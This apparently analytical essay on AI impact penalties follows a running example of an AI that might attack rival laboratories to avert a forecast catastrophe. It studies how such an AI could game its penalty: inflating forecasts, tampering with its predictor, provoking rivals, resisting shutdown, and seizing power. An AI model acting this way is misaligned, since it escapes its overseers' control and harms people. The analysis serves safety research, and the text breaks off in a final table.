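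In the running example, suppose the designer gives the AI a one-time reward of 1,000 for averting the catastrophe by a gentle rescue, and the AI can earn no other reward. Let p be 0.95 and β be 1, and suppose that 100 steps remain after the predicted date, each with its own penalty. If the AI leaves the world intact, its penalty is 95 at every step, or 9,500 in total. If it causes the catastrophe itself one step after receiving the reward, its penalty is 95 once and then 5 at each of the other 99 steps, or 590 in total. The AI therefore finishes with 410 if it saves people and then causes the catastrophe, 0 if it does nothing, and −8,500 if it saves people and leaves them alone.

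The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive. Once the AI has averted the disaster, the new baseline is an ordinary world, and causing the catastrophe would bring a penalty of 100. In the experiment, the AI left the vase safe under every penalty that used this baseline. The rescue still brings a penalty of 95, but only once.

But some offsetting is useful. Krakovna, writing as Vika, gives the example of an AI that opens the front door to go shopping. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the AI is penalized for the predicted effects of leaving the door open as soon as it opens it, and afterward it has no reason to close the door. In another example, an AI accelerates toward a pedestrian who is crossing the road. It is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and from then on hitting the pedestrian is the default. By the same reasoning, an AI that seized the rivals'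 computers during a rescue would have no reason to give them back.

She suggests going back to the inaction baseline and rewarding every state in which the task remains done. For the vase, this means a reward at each step while the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward may be large enough to make the AI ignore side effects, that many tasks have no finished state, and that continuing rewards give the AI a reason to resist shutdown. The running example shows how serious the first objection is. At p = 0.95, the reward for keeping the catastrophe averted has to exceed 95 per step before a gentle rescue beats doing nothing. The attack also averts the catastrophe, and its penalty is only 41 when calculated outcome by outcome, so the AI would choose the attack.

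Krakovna instead proposes restarting the inaction baseline from the current state each time the AI receives a task reward. Once the AI has been rewarded for averting the disaster, the baseline would be a world where the disaster was averted, as in the stepwise version, but the AI would still have a reason to clean up after itself before the reward. This works only if rewards are rare and come only when a task is actually complete. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of finishing the task, which the AI should leave alone, from its other effects, which it may undo. They regard offsetting as unsolved. Naiff and Goel add that undoing an effect long afterward can be especially harmful, because other people have made decisions that depend on it.

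### The asteroid and the two AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein do consider a rescue, though from a natural disaster. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it if someone supplied the right coordinates. A single low-impact AI would refuse to supply them, because saving the planet with certainty "is not reduced impact", as Armstrong writes in his LessWrong post *High impact from low impact*. If the category measure has one category for a hit and one for a miss, the penalty for this rescue equals the probability that the asteroid would otherwise hit.

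Their proposal has one AI, Alice, supply the laser's x-coordinate and another, Bob, supply the y-coordinate. The designers make Alice care only about worlds in which Bob is off, even if Alice is nearly certain that Bob is on. In those worlds the laser has no correct y-coordinate and misses whatever Alice does, so supplying the x-coordinate has almost no impact. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. Both therefore give correct coordinates, and the laser deflects the asteroid.

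A commenter on the post objected that Alice should allow some chance of the right y-coordinate arriving by another route. This seems manageable, because if the chance is 1%, Alice's penalty in the category measure is at most 0.01, which a modest task reward could outweigh. Another commenter asked why the scheme needs two coordinates if the designers can already make an AI act on a false assumption. The reply was that low impact and false beliefs are both easier to define than "deflect the meteor but without having undue impact", and that the scheme combines them to get that result. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's post *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), warned that if the AI has to work out the physics on its own, a "correct" coordinate might achieve its effect through some mechanism the designers never intended.

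Armstrong and Levinstein identify a more basic limit. If Alice and Bob are robots that can move around, each will notice that the other is active but still have to act as if it were not. They would invent complicated explanations for what they saw, and their behavior would become undefined. Dealing with rival laboratories would probably require months of observation, so two AIs given that job would have many chances to notice each other. The job of stopping a laboratory also doesn't divide neatly into two halves, each useless without the other.

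The AIs might instead build other agents to do the work. In his post, Armstrong warns that such an agent could behave well if the other AI is off and "completely crazily" if the other AI is on. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a rule that does nothing if the other AI is off and starts a nuclear war if it is on. The rule has no impact in the only worlds its maker cares about. Armstrong and Levinstein would like to exclude such artificial rules, but found no easy way to tell them apart from natural ones.

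A comment under Armstrong's post describes the flaw closest to the battery case. Alice assumes that the laser will miss and the asteroid will hit. Alice could then start a Ponzi scheme to pay for more computers, selling only to people who wouldn't ask for their money back before the expected impact. The scheme looks harmless because the asteroid would wipe out the losses, just as dumping the battery waste looked harmless shortly before a predicted disaster. When the asteroid misses, the harm remains. The two-AI setup keeps the penalty for rescue low by giving each AI a catastrophic baseline that its designers intend to be false.

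Armstrong and Levinstein also list a hazard that works by the same mechanism as their proposal. Several low-impact AIs could together have a large impact even if none does individually. Suppose two companies run copies of the battery AI, and each copy predicts that if it does nothing, the other will attack the rivals. Both then have a baseline of 40, and the attack leaves 40, so neither the every-change rule nor the loss-only rule penalizes either copy. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch for one problem and not a proof that there are no others.

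## What a predicted catastrophe does to penalties on the AI's own power

The running example has so far measured what people can achieve, but attainable utility preservation measures what the AI itself could achieve. A catastrophe that wrecks the AI's servers lowers that figure, and an attack that disables every rival raises it far above its ordinary level. Predicting the catastrophe therefore lowers the inaction baseline, which makes the attack a bigger change from that baseline and increases the penalty.

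### How attainable utility preservation works

Turner and colleagues assume that designers will get the reward wrong and correct it later. The correction helps only if the right goal is still achievable by then, and a factory robot with the wrong reward might already have broken expensive equipment. Nobody can write down the right goal in advance, so the penalty uses a set of auxiliary goals instead, often random ones. The method relies on the abilities to pursue different goals being correlated. Broken equipment makes it harder to build nearly any kind of widget, so an AI that keeps its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will probably keep its ability to pursue the right one.

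For each auxiliary goal, an action's Q-value is the future reward the AI can expect if it then pursues that goal as well as possible. With sums over all the auxiliary goals, the penalty for an action is

λ × Σ|Q(action) − Q(nothing)| / ΣQ(nothing)

where λ is the penalty weight. Suppose three goals would be worth 4, 3 and 3 after doing nothing, and 4, 1 and 5 after acting. The changes are 0, 2 and 2, the total under inaction is 10, and the penalty is 0.4λ.

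Dividing by the inaction total keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. It also sets an upper limit on useful values of λ in the 2019 gridworlds. Reaching the goal there ends the episode, so the AI can no longer achieve any of its auxiliary goals and the penalty is exactly λ. Since the reward for reaching the goal is 1, an AI with λ above 1 never finishes the task.

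### What the experiments found

The 2019 experiments used five gridworlds, each with one side effect for the AI to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The full design, with a stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty on every change, avoided all five. Each variant that dropped one of those features failed at least one test. In the crate world, five random auxiliary goals were enough for the full design to avoid the side effect.

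*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. SafeLife has billions of states, while the gridworlds had dozens. The AI earned reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours. The reward did not depend on green cells, and the researchers scored side effects by how far these cells ended up from the pattern that would have formed naturally. The AI had one auxiliary goal, the output of a small neural network trained on what the AI saw while moving at random.

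The AI trained with the penalty caused 28% as many side effects as an AI trained without it on one task, 39% on another, 63% on a third and about three-quarters on the fourth. It earned less reward only on the third. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, which surprised the researchers, and at high penalty weights the AI stopped moving.

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. They aren't direct evidence about rivals because, as Turner and colleagues state, the method neither assumes nor models another agent.

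Later work kept the basic comparison. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents the method as a way to build AIs that don't seek power on their own account. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lets the designer replace the Q-values with any scoring function but still uses a designated baseline action as the reference point.

### The attack when the AI's own ability counts

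Let the AI's own ability be 10 in the ordinary world, 0 after the catastrophe and 90 once it has disabled its rivals. (These numbers are again illustrative.) Doing nothing leaves it with 10(1 − p) on average, so the penalty for the attack is

90 − 10(1 − p) = 80 + 10p

The order of averaging makes no difference, because 90 is a gain in both futures. At β = 1 the attack gains 10 on the task and costs at least 80, so the AI never attacks, however bad its forecast. Other actions come out less comfortably:

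| p | Attack | Gentle rescue | Causing the catastrophe, gains only | Causing the catastrophe, every change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 83 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 86 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 89.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The penalty for the gentle rescue is only 10p, because the rescue benefits the AI only by keeping its servers running. The penalty was 100p when every change in people's prospects counted. But causing the catastrophe or dumping waste in a reservoir incurs little or no penalty, because neither makes the AI more powerful. Even the attack would be penalised only 10p if the AI wrecked the data centres with a single piece of malware and went back to designing batteries with an ability of 10.

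So the AI needs a penalty for harming people as well as one on its own power. Adding the earlier loss-only penalty, calculated outcome by outcome, gives 80 + 10p + 60(1 − p) = 140 − 50p for the original attack. This total falls as p rises but never goes below 90. For the malware version the total is 60 − 50p, which exceeds the gain of 10 until p reaches 1, where the two are equal. The AI would therefore hold off whenever p is below 1, though by only a small margin when p is close to 1.

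Dividing by the inaction total, as attainable utility preservation does, strengthens the effect. If λ is 10, the scaled penalty for the attack matches the unscaled one at p = 0. The scaled penalty is then (80 + 10p)/(1 − p), which is 215 at p = 0.6 and 1,790 at p = 0.95. At p = 1 the denominator is zero, so the designer has to set a minimum value for it.

Scaling also partly fixes the earlier problem that the AI is penalized less for harm that a catastrophe would soon have caused anyway. If the AI permanently gives up a tenth of its own ability, the catastrophe shrinks the loss and the inaction total by the same factor, so the penalty stays at a tenth of λ whatever the forecast. This works only for harm that the measure registers.

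### Forecasts in which the AI gains power anyway

The penalty doesn't deter the attack if the AI predicts that it would gain almost as much power by doing nothing. Suppose the company plans to put the battery AI in charge of all its laboratories, and the AI predicts that governments will then hand it the electricity grid and much else. Its power would reach 85 if it did nothing and 90 if it attacked, so the penalty is 5, less than the gain of 10.

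If the AI assigns probability q to this handover and otherwise expects the ordinary world, the penalty is 80 − 75q. At β = 1, the AI does better by attacking once q exceeds about 0.93. Raising the weight β does help here, because the penalty never reaches zero, and at β = 2 or more the AI does no better by attacking at any q. That protection disappears if the forecast puts the AI's power at 90 or above even when it does nothing.

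Scaling makes this case worse because the handover shrinks the change and enlarges the total that the change is divided by. With λ = 10, the penalty is 10(80 − 75q)/(10 + 75q). The gain from the attack exceeds this penalty once q passes about 0.47, so an AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of being promoted would attack.

The AI need not expect anyone to promote it, either. A Q-value assumes that the AI pursues each auxiliary goal as well as it can, and for many goals the best plan might begin with disabling the rivals. An AI that can attack now, and could still attack a step later, therefore already has an ability of nearly 90. If the attack takes one step and γ is 0.996, waiting a step lowers that ability by 80 × 0.004, so the whole penalty for attacking now is about 0.3. The one-step comparison failed the off-switch test for the same reason. Rollouts help if the opportunity closes before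 the rollout ends, as it did in that test, but not if it stays open.

The figure of 10 for the ordinary world thus assumes that the chance to attack will pass or that the designer has found a way to leave it out. Without that assumption, the penalty is about 0.3 + 89.7p, since only the catastrophe would remove that chance. At β = 1, the AI then attacks when p is below about 0.11, which is when an attack is least needed.

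### Shares of power and people's power

A designer might prefer to limit the AI's share of all power, since a power of 90 seems less alarming in a world where others have thousands. If the AI's power and everyone else's are measured on one scale, the AI has 10 and the others have 100 in the ordinary world, so its share is about 9%. After the attack it has 90 and they have 40, so its share is 69%. When the forecast contains no danger, the attack therefore raises the AI's share by 60 percentage points.

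If the catastrophe kills everyone but leaves one of the AI's servers running, with an ability of 1, the AI's share of what remains is 100%, and the attack would reduce that share. If the AI takes expectations first and penalizes only gains in its share, the penalty falls as p rises and reaches zero at about 0.66, almost the same result as with the loss-only measure of people's prospects. If a rival's system takes over instead and counts towards the total, the battery AI's baseline share is close to zero and the penalty rises slightly with p. If nothing survives, the share is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

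A penalty on the AI's share of total power depends on how much power others have, even without a catastrophe. An AI held to its present 9% share could grow from 10 units of power to 80 if it expected everyone else to grow from 100 to 800.

A penalty for reducing people's power depends on rivals too, since it is the loss-only penalty the running example began with.

### Recent proposals and their baselines

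*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five objectives, ranked from highest to lowest priority: defer to a human, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, limit its impact, and pursue its task. The gaps between their weights stop a lower objective from outweighing a higher one. The impact term takes a set of auxiliary quantities and averages how much the AI's expectation of each one changes from before it acts to after.

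The reference action in this comparison leaves the world exactly as it is, so the baseline is the AI's current belief about the present, with no forecast of what rivals will do next. If the quantity measured is people's prospects and the catastrophe is still some steps away, the penalty for the attack is 60 at every p, so the AI can't use the predicted catastrophe to excuse the attack.

If the rivals act during the same step as the AI, a harmless memo receives a penalty of 100p, because the world changes for the worse while the AI is writing it. Above p = 0.6, the attack then counts as more cautious than the memo. The starting-state baseline has the same fault, but here it is limited to a single step. Deference still takes priority, so the AI would have to propose the attack and wait, and a human could refuse. Nayebi proves bounds on how often the AI acts without approval, lies or takes an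 irreversible step, provided its objectives are learned accurately. The proofs use a game between the AI and its overseer, so a rival laboratory could enter it only as part of the environment.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses no baseline. For each person and each goal that person might have, the AI estimates the chance of success, using a model of how people behave. It combines these chances into a measure of human power in bits, so that someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits. The AI favours actions that lead to more human power in the long run. It treats waiting as one more action with a predicted result, and never computes what the world would be like without it.

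A predicted catastrophe directly lowers the score for waiting. Suppose that, at one moment, a person can attain 1,024 goals in the ordinary world, 16 after the attack and 1 after the catastrophe, which is 10, 4 and 0 bits. If the AI averaged the bits, it would prefer attacking to waiting once p, the probability of catastrophe, passed 0.6. But the formula deliberately penalizes uncertainty. With its parameters for aversion to inequality and risk set to 1, it averages the reciprocals, 1/1,024, 1/16 and 1, and the threshold drops to about 0.06. This penalty makes the AI readier to attack, because only the attack has a certain result.

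In its favour, the objective ranks a gentle rescue above both alternatives at every p, which the every-change penalty did not. The AI also chooses at random, with weighted odds, rather than always taking the top option, so passing the threshold makes the attack more likely than waiting but not certain.

The same paper considers using human power as a constraint, for example by forbidding the AI to let human power fall below its starting level, and notes that this may leave no permitted action. That could happen when the AI predicts a catastrophe, since both waiting and attacking would break the rule.

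The objective contains no term for the AI's own power, and the paper accepts that the AI might gain more power than the people it helps. It also analyses an AI with a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings, the AI disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working, unless people would lose too much during the pause. An AI that believes only it can prevent a catastrophe would expect people to lose nearly everything during a pause, and so would have a reason to disable both buttons. One suggested adjustment makes the AI assume a small chance that it will later start to minimize human power. That should count against an attack that leaves its power at 90, since an AI with that much power could do far more damage if it did start to minimize human power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the 2025 version, reports a learning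 experiment in a gridworld and calls for tests in large environments with many agents and real people.

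## How an AI's own model can produce a convenient forecast

The running example has treated p as given, but Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the AI calculates the penalty itself, with its own probability module. One of their measures depends on what an idealized reasoner with unlimited computing power would conclude, but the AI has to estimate that conclusion with the same module. In the battery case, when the AI takes expectations first, each percentage point it adds to p lowers the penalty for the attack by one point, until the penalty reaches zero at p = 0.6, even if the rivals do nothing.

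Armstrong and Levinstein argue that an AI committed to low impact should not want to corrupt the module, because it should want its future versions to have at least as little impact. They don't find this argument fully reassuring, because bad programming could defeat it. If the designer defines the relevant probabilities as the output of a particular box, the AI can lower its penalty by tampering with the box. It might also lower the penalty by changing how the system processes information before passing it to the module.

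But p can come out too high without any tampering. The AI can make an ordinary mistake, favor one model among several, or learn in training that alarming forecasts are rewarded. It can also raise p by provoking the rivals, in which case the high p is correct.

### Ordinary mistakes

Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 0.3. If the AI takes expectations first and β = 1, it attacks when its estimate is above 0.5, so it only has to overestimate the chance by a little over 0.2. If it counts losses outcome by outcome, it has to overestimate by more than 0.53.

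An AI that makes a new forecast every week can correct a low estimate the following week, but nobody can undo an attack that a high estimate sets off, so the two kinds of error don't cancel out. If each forecast has a 1% chance of wrongly passing the threshold and the errors are independent, the AI has a 65% chance of attacking at some point during the 104 weeks of the battery project. Real errors would tend to repeat from week to week, which would lower that figure.

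A language model's p can also depend on how the question is asked. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models about 60 everyday scenarios, such as someone taking an exam. Each model estimated the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure, which should add up to 100%. The average total was 4 to 17 points too high for 14 models and too low for the other two. The models didn't make this error when the scenario stated the probability. Cho and Koshiyama call a total above 100% optimistic, but exaggerating the chance of failure raises the total just as much as exaggerating the chance of success, so the result is better evidence of inconsistency than of optimism.

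The inconsistency is still large enough to matter here. GPT-5.4-mini gave average probabilities of about 57% for success and 56% for failure. If an AI answered questions about the rivals in the same way, asking for the chance of a catastrophe would give a p of 0.56, while asking for the chance of no catastrophe would give 0.57, which implies a p of 0.43. The penalty for the attack is 4 in the first case and 17 in the second, so at β = 1 whether the AI attacks depends on how the question is worded.

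The AI would make this kind of mistake even if the attack earned it no reward, so a designer can look for it by removing the battery task and the penalty, then asking the same model the question both ways.

### Choosing among uncertain models

Suppose next that the AI has five models of the rivals, all equally plausible given the evidence.

| p in the model | Loss-only penalty, expectations first | Loss-only penalty, outcome by outcome |
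|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 42 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 24 |

If the AI averages the five models, p is 0.32, the penalty with expectations first is 28, and the AI doesn't attack. If it uses the most favorable model, the penalty is 0 and it attacks. A cautious designer could have it use the least favorable model, which gives a penalty of 50. Counting losses outcome by outcome protects against these five models, since even the most favorable gives a penalty of 24. It wouldn't protect against a set that included a model with a p of 0.9, which gives a penalty of 6. The more models the AI considers, the more extreme the most favorable one is likely to be.

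Nobody has to build such a preference on purpose. An AI might draft 20 plans, each with its own forecast, and keep the plan that scores best after penalties. The winner will often be a plan whose forecast was wrong in a way that raised its score. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem that an AI planning with an accurate model may seek out the few situations where the model is wrong.

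Some designers do build in a preference for favorable models, for a good reason. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that an AI which simply fits a model to its experience can get stuck. It sees the results only of what it actually does, so it can settle on a model that is right about its present behavior and too gloomy about everything it hasn't tried. The remedy, which dates from 1982, is to choose the model with the highest value of

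average log-likelihood of the observations + α × best reward achievable if the model is true

The first term measures how well the model fits the data, and α sets the size of the bonus for promising models. As observations accumulate, α has to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the bonus still overcomes pessimistic estimates. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) bases a deep reinforcement learning method on this rule.

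Neither paper deals with impact penalties, but the rule is easy to apply to the five models. Suppose the AI can only attack or do nothing, and reward means task reward minus the penalty, with expectations taken first. The best achievable reward is then 10 under the model where p is 0.6, and 0 under the other four. If the models fit equally well, the rule selects 0.6 for any positive α. With 20 observations and an α of 0.01, the AI would select 0.6 even if the evidence made it seven times less likely than the other models.

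In ordinary exploration, the AI corrects this optimism by trying the promising action, seeing a worse result than its model predicted, and giving that model less weight. After the attack, the AI can't check its forecast this way, because nobody will ever see what the rivals would have done if it had left them alone.

The AI can also reach a convenient forecast by choosing when to stop gathering evidence, even if it interprets all the evidence correctly. Suppose p starts at 0.32 and the AI keeps investigating until p reaches 0.6, at which point it can excuse the attack, or until the danger is ruled out. If it updates correctly, each forecast is sound and the expected value of its future p stays at 0.32, so the chance of reaching 0.6 is at most 0.32/0.6, or about 53%.

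To detect a convenient forecast, an overseer needs to see the models, plans and lines of inquiry that the AI dropped, because the forecast it kept may fit the data well.

### When task reward trains the predictor

In many systems, a single network produces both the forecast and the action, and training strengthens whatever came before a high reward. If the trainer calculates the penalty from the network's own forecast, episodes with an alarming forecast get a smaller penalty and more reward. Training then makes the forecasts more alarming, even if the AI has no plan to deceive anyone.

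Penalizing inaccurate forecasts discourages exaggeration, but the penalty has to be large. Suppose the true chance is 0.3 and training subtracts w times the squared error of the forecast. Forecasting 0.6 and attacking gets a reward of 10 − 0.09w, while forecasting 0.3 and doing nothing gets 0. The honest forecast therefore gets the higher reward only if w is above about 111. An attack also leaves no outcome to compare the forecast with, so a trainer who scores only forecasts with known outcomes can't penalize the exaggeration, however large w is.

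Eysenbach and colleagues deliberately train a model and a policy (the rule by which an AI chooses actions) on one objective, so that updating either one raises a lower bound on expected reward. They restrain the model with a classifier that tries to tell real events from predicted ones. Such a classifier would have little real data to compare with the prediction that matters here, because that prediction describes events the AI prevents.

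### Experiments on motivated reasoning

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a related question, whether reward training makes language models argue for whatever the training rewarded. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained models on simulated user feedback and read the reasoning the models wrote before answering. The reasoning almost always justified harmful actions as good for the user, even when the researchers had made that as hard as possible to argue, and some of it relied on a misreading of the facts. The researchers called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward).

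Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied it more systematically with a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. In one setting, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for recommending the safe option, the risky option, the immediate payoff and the delayed payoff, respectively. Each setting had about 230 training examples and 10 rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers per example and learned from the best and the worst. The researchers then gave it written principles that required the opposite of what it had learned.

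As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and its reasoning became more strained. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning on a scale from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One researcher rated 50 examples by hand and matched the larger model's rating exactly on 27 and within one point on 46. The pattern appeared whether training had favored safety or risk, so the reasoning supported whichever one was rewarded. The written reasoning also misled a small monitoring model more and more often.

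One example comes close to a convenient forecast. The principles called for the choice with the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate payoff and justified this with the prediction "I may not even need it in a year". Nothing suggests the model weighed this prediction before using it.

Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once and report no error bars. In the four choice settings, the prompt asked the model for the answer it thought was right before it worked through the principles, which invites rationalization. A stricter prompt improved compliance, and the trend usually still appeared, though less smoothly.

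Howe and Carroll also distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning is motivated if the process is biased towards a chosen conclusion, and unfaithful if the written version doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. An AI could accurately record the reasoning behind a biased forecast, or reach a sound forecast and write down a different one.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found evidence of the latter. They tested shopping assistants before and after training for user satisfaction. Each assistant had private information on whether the feature a customer wanted was present, absent or unknown. When the feature was absent, Llama-3-8b claimed it was present 12% of the time before training and 68% afterwards. When the feature was unknown, the figure rose from 21% to 85%. The models' internal beliefs, which the researchers estimated from the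 probabilities the models gave to multiple-choice answers, had not become similarly confused. Training seemed to have weakened the models' commitment to reporting the truth more than their ability to recognize it.

The AI's information about its rivals' plans mostly falls under the "unknown" condition, where false claims were most frequent. Because of this result, it also matters which number the penalty uses. If the software reads p from the AI's written forecast, an exaggerated statement is enough to excuse the attack, even when the network still contains a better estimate. If the software reads an internal estimate, the finding is somewhat reassuring, although a multiple-choice answer is also an output and may not be what guides the model's actions.

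Some evidence also comes from inside the network. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint favoring one option. They counted an answer as motivated when the hint changed it to the hinted option, and kept only cases where the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. They then trained probes, which are classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Before the model had written a word, the probes ranked a motivated case above one that wasn't 65% to 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In one model, a probe could identify the hinted option almost perfectly at the start of the reasoning, hardly better than chance in the middle, and almost perfectly again near the end. We would expect this pattern if the model sometimes settles on an answer first and argues for it afterwards.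 But the researchers used planted hints to create the pressure and didn't train the models by reward.

Cho and Koshiyama compared the probabilities that 11 models stated before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The sum of the success and failure estimates fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models. Post-training can therefore change a model's stated probabilities a lot without any new evidence about the world. But it combines several methods, so the comparison can't show that reward for a task caused the shift.

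None of these experiments used an impact penalty or asked a model to predict a rival. They make it likely that an AI trained by reward would write a convincing case for a convenient p, but it is unknown whether the estimate it plans with would also shift. To test this, a designer could train copies with different rewards and compare their forecasts from the same evidence. If p is higher in the copies that gain from an attack, the reward has influenced the predictor.

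### Provoking the rivals

The AI can also raise p by making the danger worse. Under a stepwise inaction baseline, the default includes everything the AI has already done and the reactions of anyone it has alarmed. Suppose p is 0.3 and the AI openly probes the rivals' networks. The rivals get scared and drop their safety tests to finish sooner, and p rises to 0.6.

If the AI compares states only one step ahead, the probing incurs almost no penalty. The attack then has a baseline of 40, so it incurs no penalty if the measure takes expectations before comparing outcomes and counts only losses.

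Rollouts close this gap if they predict the reaction to the probing. The rollout after the probing is worth 40 and the one without it is worth 70, so the probing gets a penalty of 30. The attack that follows adds no penalty, and the total of 30 equals the penalty for an unprovoked attack at p = 0.3. If the AI instead counts losses outcome by outcome, provoking first raises the total penalty. The probing adds 30 and the attack adds 24, for a total of 54, compared with 42 for an unprovoked attack.

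Rollouts fail if the AI's model doesn't predict how rivals will react to its probing. The AI then receives no penalty for the probing, and the baseline includes the rivals' alarm as if the AI had not caused it. An AI whose predictor is trained by task reward can therefore gain from failing to predict how others will respond to it.

They also fail if the harm is far away. Suppose the catastrophe is 200 steps off and γ is 0.99. The provocation now costs 30 × 0.99^200, or about 4. If the AI waits until the catastrophe is imminent, the attack is free, and it has paid 4 for a gain of 10. An unprovoked attack at that point would have cost 30. (An AI that discounted its own future reward at the same rate would value the gain at only 1.3 and wouldn't bother.)

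The stepwise baseline also discourages an AI from undoing its own harmful effects. If the measure counts every change, the battery AI would be penalized another 30 for calming the rivals down again, just as the AI that speeds towards a pedestrian in Vika's example would probably be penalized for stopping.

An inaction baseline measured from the start does better than a stepwise one. Suppose the AI has alarmed the rivals by accident. Had it done nothing from the start, p would still be 0.3, so the baseline is 70. If the measure takes expectations first and counts only losses, the attack scores 10 − 30 = −20, doing nothing scores −30, and sending regulators proof of the danger scores 9, so the AI sends the proof. Under the stepwise baseline it would attack, because neither attacking nor sending the proof has a penalty and the attack gains 10.

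Checking the forecast's accuracy won't reveal provocation, because the forecast is right. Provocation can be detected from timing, if p rises after the AI's dealings with the rivals. An overseer would need dated forecasts, a log of those dealings, and an estimate of what p would have been without them.

### When an AI has a reason to alter its predictor

Designers can use causal influence diagrams to work out which of these problems a design has. Each diagram has a node for each decision, each relevant fact about the world and each source of reward, with arrows from causes to effects. An AI can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its reward.

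In the battery case, one path runs from the AI's decisions to the state of the battery project and on to task reward, as the designer intended. The penalty has arrows coming in from the state of the world and from the predictor. If the AI can edit the predictor, there is a second path:

decision → predictor → penalty → reward

If the true p is 0.3, an edit that raises the predictor's output to 0.6 removes a penalty of 30. The AI can then earn 10 by attacking instead of 0, so it gains up to 10 from the edit.

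A designer can prevent this by scoring every plan with the predictor as it stands when the AI makes the plan. The plan "edit the predictor, then attack" would get a penalty based on 0.3 and score −20, so the edit would be useless. This is a more exact version of the argument that Armstrong and Levinstein found only partly reassuring. It works only if the penalty refers to the predictor's present calculation rather than to whatever the predictor outputs later. They also worry more generally that an AI will try to change any goal that isn't a utility function (a fixed ranking of outcomes), and the penalty isn't one.

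Training the predictor separately removes a different arrow, the one from task reward to the predictor during training. The predictor learns only from the accuracy of its forecasts, so the reward for batteries never adjusts it. This removes both the pressure towards alarming forecasts that arises when one network does both jobs and the reward for being naive about provocation.

Training the predictor separately doesn't remove all of the AI's influence. If the battery AI writes the reports on rival laboratories that the predictor learns from, its decisions still affect the penalty, because even a perfectly honest predictor will rely on those reports. The designer can use sources the AI can't influence, or freeze the predictor, though a frozen predictor won't be updated on evidence of a real danger either. Separate training also doesn't stop the AI from searching for plans that the predictor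 happens to misjudge, which it can do without influencing the predictor.

An AI's decision can provoke rivals into becoming more dangerous, which raises the forecast risk of catastrophe. Isolating the predictor doesn't prevent this, because a good predictor should account for the increased danger. The baseline therefore has to exclude the part of the danger that the AI created.

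## Testing forecasts of what rivals will do

A predictor that training hasn't distorted can still be wrong, so someone has to decide whether to believe its p. For the battery AI, an overseer could take five steps (an illustration, like the numbers in the example):

1. State the event, the actors and the date.
2. Find the value of p at which the decision flips.
3. Compare that value with the spread of credible forecasts.
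4. Ask what evidence would move the forecast, and how far.
5. Test how the forecast changes if the rivals respond to one another.

### The event, the actors and the date

"Other actors cause a catastrophe" is too vague to forecast. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. But the median expert gave a 2% chance by 2050 of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

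Suppose the battery AI's software counts the smaller event as a catastrophe and values the world after it at 0. With p at 0.62, a loss-only penalty that takes expectations first is zero, and the AI wrecks data centres in several countries to prevent something that might be no worse than a train crash. Even the institute's larger event is milder than the one in the running example. If value falls in proportion to deaths, losing a tenth of humanity leaves the world at 90. The attack leaves the world at 40, so the penalty is at least 50 and the attack is never worthwhile, even when the event is certain.

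The survey also covers catastrophes caused by anyone's AI, including the battery AI, whereas p should cover only those caused by rivals. Without a date, p also has no fixed value, since the same experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100.

### Where the decision flips, and what forecasters believe

With a loss-only measure and β = 1, the thresholds for p were 0.5 when taking expectations first and about 0.83 when comparing outcome by outcome. An overseer who knows these thresholds can ignore most disagreements about p, because the AI leaves the rivals alone whether p is 0.01 or 0.2.

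The table gives median forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters' figures come from insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article about the survey. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduced a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models.

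| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
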